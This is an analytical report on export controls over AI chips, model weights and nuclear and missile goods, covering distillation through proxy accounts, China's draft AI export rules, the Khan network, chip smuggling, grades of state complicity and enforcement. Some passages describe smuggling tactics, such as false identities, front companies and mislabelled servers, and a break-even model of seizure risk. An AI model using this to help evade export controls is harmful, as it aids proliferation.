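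The US government can still restrict a model without a rule written specifically for model weights. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

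### The US response to distillation

Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build a competing model, but breaching those terms is normally a civil matter. The methods used to gain access may be easier to prosecute, since using a stolen card or access key can be a crime whatever the purpose. Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung took a similar approach to chips, charging forgery and breach of trust.

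So far the US government has mostly issued warnings. In an April memo, Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale campaigns, and the State Department then sent a cable asking diplomats around the world to raise the issue, according to TechRadar (2026). Commerce officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft. The November additions to the Entity List included an Alibaba subsidiary, but as part of the Megaspeed case rather than for distillation.

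Lawfare doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese developers. In September the three agencies gave American companies more practical advice, such as sharing information with cloud providers and resellers. They also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

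### China's draft controls

China may soon control the export of models more formally than the United States does. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents, chip designs and computing clusters.

The draft covers the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A model would qualify if it had at least two trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Shivam adds a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure the United States used. Accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information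 whose leak could harm national security or the economy. That requirement would reduce the number of models covered.

The controls would not cover technology that is already public. For other exports involving open-source development, the ministry promised automatic licensing, which lets an export go ahead once the company has registered it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Installing a covered model on machines abroad would count as an export, but selling access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. A foreign developer could therefore still distil a Chinese model through paid access, even if China restricted its weights.

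The public consultation ran until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad, or when a foreign entity takes control of it. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. That would fit the lenient treatment of open releases, which have attracted users around the world for Chinese developers. But registration also gives officials a chance to object before a developer publishes.

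### Where the comparison with smuggling holds

The trade in accounts closely resembles the trade in transducers and chips. False identities serve the same purpose as false end-user statements, and MiniMax's alleged proxy service differs from a front company only in what it supplies. Most of the accounts that Moonshot allegedly used appeared to be in third countries, Singapore and Japan, which hid the customer's location. Several buyers can also share one intermediary. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it attributed to Alibaba, much as one Hong Kong company secretary served firms supplying both Iran and Russia.

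Anthropic, however, runs the model itself, sees every request and can cut a customer off, whereas MKS Instruments could not watch its gauges once they had left Massachusetts. But a reseller who delivers one of the model's answers can keep a copy and sell it again, while a freight forwarder no longer has a gauge after delivering it.

Stolen weights would be even harder to contain, because every copy is as good as the original and a thief needs to succeed only once. Two terabytes of weights can be carried on a single hard drive or sent over a network, which avoids customs. The closest parallel is the electronic files of Khan's network, which investigators could never be sure they had recovered. But a customer with those files still had to build the centrifuges, while someone with the weights and enough chips can start using the model.

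Developers who use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, have to keep collecting new answers because old ones lose value as better models appear. In this respect, distillation resembles supplying a missile factory, which needs continuing deliveries.

The open release of an AI model has no real counterpart in the nuclear or missile trade, where no company lawfully publishes a working product for anyone to copy. The recipient needs no broker, false name or front company. A government that wants to keep the model from a particular country has to act before the developer publishes it, because afterwards there is no licence application to refuse.

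## How far governments are involved

Almost every transfer described so far involved some government besides the customer's own. Officials licensed the goods, inspected them, lent money against them or heard warnings about them, and sometimes they knew nothing. Calling all these governments "complicit" would hide the differences. Computer attacks raise the same difficulty. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argued that analysts fixate on tracing an attack technically, and distinguished attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct.

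A comparable scale for procurement could have five grades.

| Grade | What the government does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Orders the transfer, or has a body under its orders carry it out | State contracts and payments, written instructions, soldiers who deliver the goods |
| Assisting | Helps with a transfer that others arranged | State aircraft, embassies or laboratories; loans; licences granted in knowledge of the real user |
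| Knowingly tolerating | Knows about the trade, could stop it and lets it continue | A specific warning to officials with the power to act, followed by inaction |
| Failing to prevent | Lacks the laws, staff or attention to stop it | Legal gaps, few inspections, no sign that senior officials knew |
| Deceived | Makes a real attempt at control, but someone misleads it | False papers that survived an honest check, and prompt action once officials learned the truth |

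Each grade applies to one government's part in one transfer during one period. A specific warning is the most useful way to tell tolerating a trade from failing to prevent it, because it establishes what officials knew and when. After Chinese diplomats discussed Karl Lee's company with American diplomats in 2008, the Chinese government could no longer claim not to know about him. Officials may still have an innocent reason for not acting on a warning, such as weak evidence, so the case that they are tolerating the trade grows stronger with each warning they ignore.

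A payment from a government budget shows who the customer was, but little about whether the seller's government was involved. The use of state assets is stronger evidence of involvement, because a trader can't hire an air force plane on the open market, although a corrupt officer might lend him one.

A seller's private status is weak evidence about whether a government directed a transfer, because a government that wants to deny its role will also choose a seller who looks private. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government directs 20% of a certain kind of transfer, and that private firms handle 90% of the directed transfers and 95% of the others. Learning that the seller is private then lowers the chance of state direction only from 20% to 19%. If air force planes carry the goods in half of the directed transfers and 2% of the others, seeing such a plane would raise the chance from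 19% to about 86%.

### Direction, control and assistance in international law

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. International courts often rely on them, although they are not a treaty.

A state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces. It is responsible even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, provided they are acting in an official capacity, but not when their conduct is so far removed from their duties that they are in effect acting as private individuals.

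Article 8 attributes the conduct of private people to a state if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct in question. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because there was no clear proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser standard, "overall control", which requires the state to help plan and supervise military operations as well as provide money and equipment. A government that merely tolerates a smuggler meets neither standard.

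State ownership of a company does not by itself make the state responsible for what the company does. The International Law Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. China's missile sale to Saudi Arabia would easily count as an act of the state under this test. Wuhan Sanjiang's sale of navigation instruments to Iran might not, even though the company belonged to a state missile group.

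Article 16 applies only when one state helps another. The helper must know the circumstances that make the other state's act wrongful and must intend to facilitate the act. The act must also be one that would be wrongful if the helper did it. The United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act* sets the same conditions about knowledge and wrongfulness for a state that directs another. A government that helped Iran to evade Security Council sanctions could therefore be responsible under article 16. If it helped a private broker who was selling to Iran, a lawyer would have to show that the help was meant for the Iranian state.

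Resolution 1540 partly fills this gap, because the UN Security Council forbade states to give "any form of support" to private proliferators and required states to enforce laws against them. International lawyers usually take a duty of prevention to mean that a state must take reasonable measures but need not guarantee that they will work.

The resolution covers missiles and drones only if they are specially designed to deliver those weapons, so ordinary attack drones fall outside it. It also requires countries to control exports of "related materials", meaning goods on treaty or national control lists that could help to make the weapons. An AI chip might qualify if someone could use it to design a warhead, but it is unclear whether a country must control exports of a chip that is on the American list but not on its own.

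### Why toleration falls between the rules

A government may know a broker's name, address and customers and still leave him in business. Such a government has not instructed the broker and does not control him, and it has not clearly "supported" him unless support includes tolerating him. It has probably failed to enforce its laws, but the same legal term applies to a poor country with too few customs officers.

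In *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, Varga (2020) explains that international law has no general rule against a state's complicity in the wrongdoing of private actors. Courts must therefore either find only that the state failed to prevent the wrongdoing, which understates what the government did, or attribute the private act to the state, which holds it responsible for something nobody did on its behalf.

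In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, tribunals often treated a state that failed to prevent or punish a crime against a foreigner as an accomplice, and based compensation on the harm the criminal had done. Varga identifies a 1925 case as the turning point, after which tribunals gradually abandoned this theory. In that case, the United States claimed $25,000 from Mexico for failing to catch the killer of an American named Byron Janes. Varga proposes a new complicity rule, but thinks the case for it is strongest in human rights law and the law of war. Even if states accepted the rule there, it would not automatically extend to export controls.

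Toleration is also hard to prove. The best evidence is usually a warning from another government, which may keep the warning secret to protect its source. The American cables about Karl Lee are especially useful because a leak made them public.

### What Pakistan's leaders and generals knew

Pakistan's government has always maintained that Khan acted without its approval. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) quotes President Musharraf as saying that no government or military official had been found to be involved. General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the military division responsible for nuclear planning, said senior commanders knew nothing about Khan's dealings with North Korea until 2000.

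Clary's thesis supports much of this account. Dawn quotes Clary as writing that there is "no proof" the Pakistani state was aware of the transfers, and that bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland show that Khan and his associates were the ones who benefited. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a broader claim from the thesis, that for the first time everything needed for a nuclear weapon was outside state control. The bank accounts are good evidence that Khan had a private motive, but weaker evidence about what his superiors knew, since a general could approve a sale without taking a share of the money.

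The Washington Times (2004) reported that Musharraf also said he first received specific details of Khan's worldwide operations from two senior American officials in October 2003. This is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's own investigation of Khan in 2000 and his removal from the laboratory in 2001. Musharraf may have meant only details of the foreign suppliers, but by then he had known for at least two years that there were grounds to investigate Khan.

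The opposing account is that the sales were state policy, or at least had the army's approval. Mishra makes this case in detail, writing for an Indian defence institute with an interest in showing Pakistan's guilt. The army guarded the nuclear sites and military intelligence watched them, so Mishra finds it inconceivable that Khan shipped centrifuges abroad without official approval. An army brigadier who headed security at Khan's laboratory reportedly helped arrange the shipments to Iran in 1994 and 1995. Many shipments to North Korea reportedly left on chartered and Pakistan Air Force planes. Khan reportedly told investigators that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs, Abdul Waheed and Jehangir Karamat, knew about and approved his dealings with North Korea.

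The presence of guards is weaker evidence of government involvement than it first seems, because the guards' job was to keep outsiders out, and a security chief who was helping Khan would not have reported him. Khan had a strong reason to spread the blame when investigators questioned him. His later statement on television that he had acted alone is no more reliable, because he made it just before his pardon. The air force flights are the strongest evidence, but they too could have had another purpose, since Pakistan was openly buying North Korean weapons.

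Musharraf himself may have weakened the official account. He told Pakistani journalists that between 1988 and 1999 only the president, the army chief and Khan knew about the nuclear programme's affairs. If so, the army chief was one of two people in a position to supervise Khan. The elected government knew much less. Benazir Bhutto reportedly could not get the army's permission to visit Kahuta even when she was prime minister.

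Mishra's weakest evidence is a newspaper advertisement of July 2000, in which Pakistan's commerce ministry printed an application form for exporting nuclear materials and equipment, including enriched uranium and reactors. The advertisement suggests that the government was willing to consider nuclear exports. But it does not clearly show that the government was running a secret trade, because it asked exporters to apply for permission.

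Several accounts fall between these two. Newsline (2004), a Pakistani magazine, reported that most analysts doubted military leaders could have missed such a large trade, and that investigators had questioned Karamat and another former army chief, Aslam Beg. The Washington Times called it more than likely that Pakistan's main intelligence service knew but did not tell Musharraf, though this seems to be an inference from Musharraf's friendship with President Bush.

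Mark Fitzpatrick, who led the writing of the International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier on the network, told Dawn that Beg had "encouraged" sales to other countries. He found no evidence that Pakistan sold the technology to pay for its own programme. The dossier describes the sales to Libya as almost entirely private and beyond state control, but leaves open how much past governments knew about the network's other sales.

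According to Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*, the Pakistani state and military arranged a barter with North Korea in 1994 to obtain missile technology. In this account, Khan sold to Iran in the mid-1990s without military approval, because Pakistan and Iran were by then on opposite sides in Afghanistan. His later sales to North Korea and Libya were also his own initiative.

This approach is the most plausible because the evidence differs between customers. Bhutto admitted bringing missile blueprints back from North Korea in 1993, so the state wanted something that North Korea had. Musharraf said Pakistan paid for everything it received and exchanged no nuclear technology. Bhutto thought a barter was quite possible, but placed it in 1998, when Pakistan was short of money after its nuclear tests. Both had a motive for answering as they did, since she was out of office by 1998 and he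 was defending the army. No comparable state interest explains Libya's order, which workshops in several countries were filling for cash.

Pakistan's conduct after the exposure is hard to interpret. It refused to let outsiders question Khan, and in May 2006 it declared the case closed. According to the Arms Control Association, the announcement of Khan's pardon did not mention confiscating his profits. A government hiding its own role would act this way, but so might one protecting a national hero or keeping secrets about its bomb and the Chinese help it had received.

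The claim that Khan was a rogue scientist is a weaker defence for Pakistan in law than in politics. If he used his official position to send out machines from a government laboratory, Pakistan could be responsible even if he disobeyed orders. But Pakistan would be responsible only if it had also broken a legal obligation, and few binding rules clearly applied to the network's transfers, apart perhaps from the UN embargo on Libya. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council did not adopt Resolution 1540 until April 2004, after the network had collapsed.

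Other governments also played a part in Khan's trade. The Arms Control Association notes that American intelligence tracked his activities for more than two decades, while Washington made little attempt to dismantle the network. The United States therefore knowingly tolerated at least his purchases for Pakistan. It is less clear how early the Americans understood that he was also selling.

### China's part in the chip trade

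China has no general duty to enforce American export controls, so tolerating chip smugglers does not break any obvious international rule. The scale can still describe China's involvement, but the evidence is mixed.

Beijing has discouraged some purchases from Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegations. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. One aim of Chinese policy is to replace foreign technology, and Nvidia's sales in China take business from domestic manufacturers.

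Beijing's rejection of Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D chips counts against the idea that it is directing a general campaign to buy Nvidia chips by any means. But Nvidia had weakened both chips to comply with American rules. The smuggled chips were mostly more powerful ones, such as the H100, H200 and B300, which Chinese manufacturers found harder to match, so a government could sensibly reject the weaker chips and still welcome these.

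There is also evidence of military demand. ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of procurement documents. The investigation found that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons research institute, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips from resellers since 2020. The United States had blacklisted the institute in 1997. Many of the chips went to a laboratory that studies computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

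The weapons institute was part of the state, and procurement documents are strong evidence that it bought American chips. The documents do not show that China's leaders knew about the purchases, and the resellers may have been ordinary traders acting without instructions. The purchases also began before the October 2022 controls, when most customers in China could still buy such chips freely. They show that the institute wanted American processors, but not that it received any of the servers in the recent smuggling cases.

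American politicians have made broader claims. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) described DeepSeek as Beijing's leading AI company and said it had to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips. Even if this is correct, it concerns a private company's needs. Associated Press' *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026) quotes three House committee chairmen who spoke of Nvidia products being diverted for Chinese military purposes, but the quoted statement gives no example. Among the known prosecutions, only the indictment of Greg Lui alleges sales to the Chinese government.

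State money is another possible sign of assistance. An arm of AVIC and a leasing firm owned by local government financed some of the servers listed in Chinese loan records. These lenders knew what hardware they were financing, since it was their collateral. But they may have treated the deals as ordinary loans, particularly if the borrower had broken no Chinese law.

On this evidence, Beijing is best described as knowingly tolerating the smuggling. After several public indictments, Chinese officials must know about the trade, and there is little sign that they have tried to stop it. Some state bodies have gone further by buying or financing chips, but nothing public shows that the central government organised the smuggling networks.

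### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore had less reason to help. Both want American investment in data centres, and neither needs the chips to reach China. Their conduct is mostly consistent with failing to prevent the trade, with some deception by the companies involved.

Malaysia responded late, in July 2025, by requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an item that is not on Malaysia's own strategic list, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports*. The trade ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. It had also begun to examine whether anyone had broken Malaysian law in connection with servers linked to a fraud case in Singapore.

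The permit rule lets Malaysia prosecute these shipments under local law, which it previously could not do for many of them. But the rule relies on exporters to give 30 days' notice and declare what they are shipping, and smugglers who label servers as "storage chassis" will not do so.

An allegation in the Lui case could change Malaysia's grade. An alleged conspirator is said to have told a Malaysian government official by email that 27 servers had gone to China. If the official had the power to act and did nothing, this would be evidence of toleration. However, the official's rank and response are not public, and the email alone does not establish what ministers knew.

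Singapore has been more active, and its police were looking into Megaspeed before they learned of the American inquiry. It could still have done more to prevent diversion, because it chooses not to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. That policy is different from knowingly letting a particular shipment through.

Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that a November 2026 US rule requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because traders might send the chips on to China. The rule is based on that risk and is not a finding that these governments helped.

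### The chips that Washington approved

The United States has approved far more chips for China than the known smugglers delivered. Licensing records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent MI325X, for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than 30 times the 20,000 to 26,000 smuggled chips estimated from known cases. It is also about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

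Very few of the approved chips may have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

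President Trump announced the policy on semiconductor exports to China in December 2025, which included a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says BIS will review applications case by case if they meet certain security requirements. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), makes BIS and other agencies responsible for these reviews. Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to MeriTalk.

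Officials knew that the chips had military uses. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, pointed out in a letter that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern military applications". Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former US official, called this "astonishing". However, being on the list does not by itself prohibit exports to a company or show that any of the four would have passed the chips to the army.

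Licensing these sales counts as assistance on the scale because the US government approved specific transfers, knew who had applied to receive the chips and expected a share of the money. This does not make it misconduct, since the government was acting openly under its own law and no international rule forbids it to sell AI chips to China. The scale measures how large a part a government played, so a lawful sale can rank above smuggling that officials failed to notice.

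Some approvals might deserve a different grade. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) says that Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, calls fronts for smugglers. *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at both addresses. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through them. If BIS had, the case would resemble that of the pressure transducers, where officials granted licences for shell companies. The grade would then depend on how carefully anyone had checked, since an empty office is easier to discover than a false name supplied by a manufacturer's staff.

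### Grades for nine transfers

The confidence ratings below apply to the grade, not to whether the transfer took place. For cases that rest on indictments, the grade assumes the main allegations are true.

| Transfer | Government | Grade | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia, 1988 | China | Directing | High | A state company made the deal, and military staff maintained the missiles |
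| Khan's purchases for Pakistan, from the 1970s | United States | Knowingly tolerating | High | Intelligence officials tracked him and persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him |
| Centrifuge technology to North Korea, 1990s | Pakistan | Assisting | Medium | Reported air force flights and a state interest in missiles, but disputed testimony |
| Used centrifuges to Iran, 1994–95 | Pakistan | Knowingly tolerating | Low | The machines probably came from a guarded state laboratory, but senior officers' knowledge is uncertain |
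| Centrifuge parts made abroad for Libya, 2001–03 | Pakistan | Failing to prevent | Medium | Private workshops made the parts, though Pakistan already had suspicions about Khan |
| Karl Lee's missile parts to Iran, after 2008 | China | Knowingly tolerating | High | Repeated American warnings and years without a public prosecution |
| Pressure transducers to Iran, from 2009 | United States | Deceived | High | The manufacturer's sales staff supplied false customer names |
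| Lui's AI servers through Malaysia, 2023–24 | Malaysia | Failing to prevent | Medium | Malaysia had no permit rule for the chips, but one official allegedly learned where they went |
| Licensed H200 and MI325X chips for China, 2025–26 | United States | Assisting | High | The Commerce Department approved the sales, though few chips seem to have arrived |

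## Enforcement against private networks

Diplomatic pressure and sanctions work best on state companies, because a government can order them to stop selling and they have foreign business to lose. A small trading firm has little to lose and can reopen under another name. To stop it, its government would have to investigate it and prove that it broke a local law, and places like Hong Kong often have no such law.

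Small firms can also reopen faster than officials can act against them. The United States put Denis Makkaveev's Hong Kong freight company on the Entity List in 2023. According to Reuters' *US blacklist on China is riddled with errors outdated details*, he got around the listing by registering two new firms, which took less than a week. He says he only handles logistics and does not trade in military goods. Adding a name to the list requires a majority vote by a committee from several government departments. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculated that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

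Governments therefore also seize a company's goods, freeze its bank account or arrest its owner, which is harder to recover from than losing a company name.

### Catch-all controls

Catch-all controls, which depend on what the exporter knows or suspects, can apply to ordinary goods. In December 2005 a Dutch court convicted Henk Slebos, an old university friend of Khan's, over five unlicensed exports to a Pakistani institute widely believed to buy for Khan's laboratory. *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005) lists the goods as graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, O-rings and a chemical, triethanolamine. Most of these are ordinary industrial supplies, and they were sensitive mainly because of the customer.

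The control fails when the exporter suspects nothing, so a broker who knows the rule has a good reason to keep the manufacturer ignorant. Staff at SCOPE, a Malaysian factory, thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The factory made 15% of the centrifuge components meant for Libya, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

### Lists of firms and addresses

Listing a company can put it out of business because banks and suppliers avoid it. Win Key Ltd, a Hong Kong company, shipped $104 million of restricted goods to Russia in 2023, according to Russian customs data that Reuters reviewed. BIS listed it that October, and it dissolved the following May. It is unclear whether another company took over its customers.

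Other listed companies kept trading. Reuters visited the addresses of 92 of them and found that 20 had exported restricted items to Russia in December 2023, worth $7.5 million in all, less than Win Key alone had averaged per month. Some of the 92 were added to the list only in 2024, so some of the 20 may not have been on it at the time.

A listed firm can also change its name. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company had adopted seemingly unrelated names. The list therefore becomes less effective when nobody updates it. BIS added no one between October 2025 and November 2026. At its earlier pace, it would have made about 11 rounds of additions in that period.

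Mistakes on the list can hurt innocent people. Reuters checked almost 100 entries and found wrong or outdated details in 26. One entry gave the address of a warehouse belonging to Doris Au, a door-lock seller whose company has a name similar to Win Key's. Her bank closed her account, foreign suppliers stopped shipping to her, and she estimates her losses at more than $600,000. She asked BIS to correct the entry, but two former officials said the agency tends to be sceptical of such appeals.

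In June 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to list addresses as well, starting with eight in Hong Kong. The results are mixed. One company secretary used by Emily Liu's network dropped two sanctioned clients, but another moved to a new building. The Wisconsin Project suggests listing the new addresses as company secretaries move, though the Bureau would still have to keep track of each move.

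### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered a company's branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries, which are legally separate. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS wrote that listed companies could exploit this by creating new foreign companies, and that it had spent much effort adding those companies to the list one by one. Its affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September, automatically restricted any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

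Listed parties' holdings are added together, so the rule covers a company if one listed party owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. Exporters are liable even if they did not know who owned the customer. If they cannot find out, they must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 companies in China alone.

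The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule was still not in force in early December 2026.

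The clearest result of the Affiliates Rule so far is diplomatic. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals. But Koren and Spicher say the rule had led China to retaliate. If the rare earth restrictions were part of that retaliation, the United States suspended the rule largely to undo its effects.

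Even if the rule were in force, it would miss many small networks. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that the rule depends on ownership rather than control, and that it excludes American companies. It would not cover Aivres, the California server maker whose Chinese parent group is blacklisted. It also might not cover Makkaveev's new firms, because no listed party would own them if he owned them himself and was not personally listed. Emily Liu's network also used companies that her relatives had registered. BIS tells exporters to treat shared directors and similar ties as warning signs, but this only helps if exporters can find those ties.

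### Banks, seizures and undercover companies

Financial sanctions and the fear of them affect even traders who never use an American bank directly. Makkaveev said that banks shunned him after the listing, and the US warning to Indian banks seems to have helped sharply cut some Indian exports to Russia. But Makkaveev found a way to get paid through e-commerce platforms. Liu's network also survived the Treasury's 2017 sanctions, and its full extent became public only when prosecutors unsealed an indictment in January 2024.

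Interdiction, or stopping goods in transit, can work even when the seller is out of reach. In 1990 Jordan impounded goods that the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner had sent to Iraq's centrifuge programme. This kept the goods from Iraq but did not stop Tinner, who was helping Libya by the late 1990s. The seizure of the BBC China in 2003 achieved far more because it helped to expose the rest of Khan's network.

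Intelligence agencies can also set up companies to infiltrate a network. In June 2003 Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, signed a contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company that paid them $1 million. In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz consider the recruitment a success and say the sons gave important help in breaking up Khan's network. The Swiss judges were less sure, because the family would not explain in detail what it had contributed.

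The operation also made the Tinners harder to prosecute. The Bush administration pressed Switzerland to treat them favourably, and the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies that officials had overlooked. Foreign governments and the IAEA also held evidence that the order did not cover.

### When smuggling pays

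The amount of enforcement a smuggler can tolerate depends on his mark-up. Suppose he spends 1 on a shipment and sells it for 1 + *m* if it arrives, where *m* is the mark-up. The authorities seize it with probability *q*, in which case he gets nothing. His expected profit is (1 − *q*)(1 + *m*) − 1, which is positive as long as *q* is below *m*/(1 + *m*). With a 50% mark-up the limit is 0.5/1.5, so he can lose one shipment in three and still break even.

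Fines and prison lower the limit, but only if the authorities convict the trader as well as seize the goods. Let *r* be the chance that a seizure leads to the trader's conviction, and let *f* be the penalty as a multiple of the shipment's cost, with prison time converted into money. The limit becomes *m*/(1 + *m* + *rf*). The table uses an invented penalty of five times the shipment's cost.

| Mark-up | Break-even loss rate, no penalty | Penalty after one seizure in ten | Penalty after every seizure |
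|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 14% |
| 300% | 75% | 67% | 33% |

With a 50% mark-up, a heavy penalty lowers the limit from 33% to 25% if it rarely follows a seizure, and to 8% if it always does. A trader who stays in a country that will not extradite him is close to the first column, whatever sentence the law provides. However, the calculation assumes he is indifferent to risk, and many people would give up a profitable business to avoid even a small chance of prison.

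The buyer can also raise the price. If the authorities seize half of all shipments, a mark-up of 100% keeps the trade going. If they seize three quarters, the mark-up has to be 300%. Governments that want weapons may be willing to pay this much. Russell and Boureston (2012), in *Illicit Trafficking Challenges*, report that Pakistan's buyers paid inflated prices to persuade suppliers to overlook licence requirements. Some customers also pay in advance, as Alan Hao Hsu's customers did for AI chips. The customer may then bear the cost of a seizure, which leaves conviction as the trader's main risk.

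### What happened to Khan's associates in court

In January 2012, the US Justice Department reported more than 250 procurement cases over five years, according to Russell and Boureston. The record against Khan's network is much weaker. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people in the network, and MacCalman (2016) concludes in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* that prosecutors convicted very few of them.

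The table lists the main outcomes, including two cases about supplies to Pakistan. Most details come from Albright and Rietz, but the Tinners' sentences are those DW reported.

| Person | Country | Outcome | Time in custody and other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest Piffl | Germany | Three and a half years in prison, 1998, for exports to Pakistan | Not known |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, but conditional | Mostly house arrest |
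| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, suspended, 2008 | Mostly house arrest |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, 2008 | About two years, one of them awaiting extradition from Switzerland |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | 18 months, six of them suspended, on appeal in 2009, for exports to Pakistan | Fines of 135,000 euros |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, 2012 | Already served before the verdict |
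| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, 2012 | Already served before the verdict |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended, 2012 | Five months during the investigation |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Never charged | Four years under an internal security law |
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned, 2004 | Several years of house arrest |

Peter Griffin, his son Paul and the directors of SCOPE were never in the dock, and neither were most of the smaller suppliers.

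Lerch's case shows how hard it was to assemble evidence. His first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* attributes this to documents the government had withheld, while BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* says the judges had thrown out testimony from Tahir. Both may have contributed.

Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany for Lerch's second trial. According to TIME, he sent written testimony, but the court could not use it because German law entitles defendants to cross-examine their accusers. South Africa refused to send two other associates, and the CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share what they knew. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charges, and Lerch admitted illegally exporting vacuum equipment. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that Germany could not prove Lerch had knowingly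 helped Libya's weapons programme. A conviction for a serious offence under Germany's law on weapons of war could have brought up to 15 years in prison.

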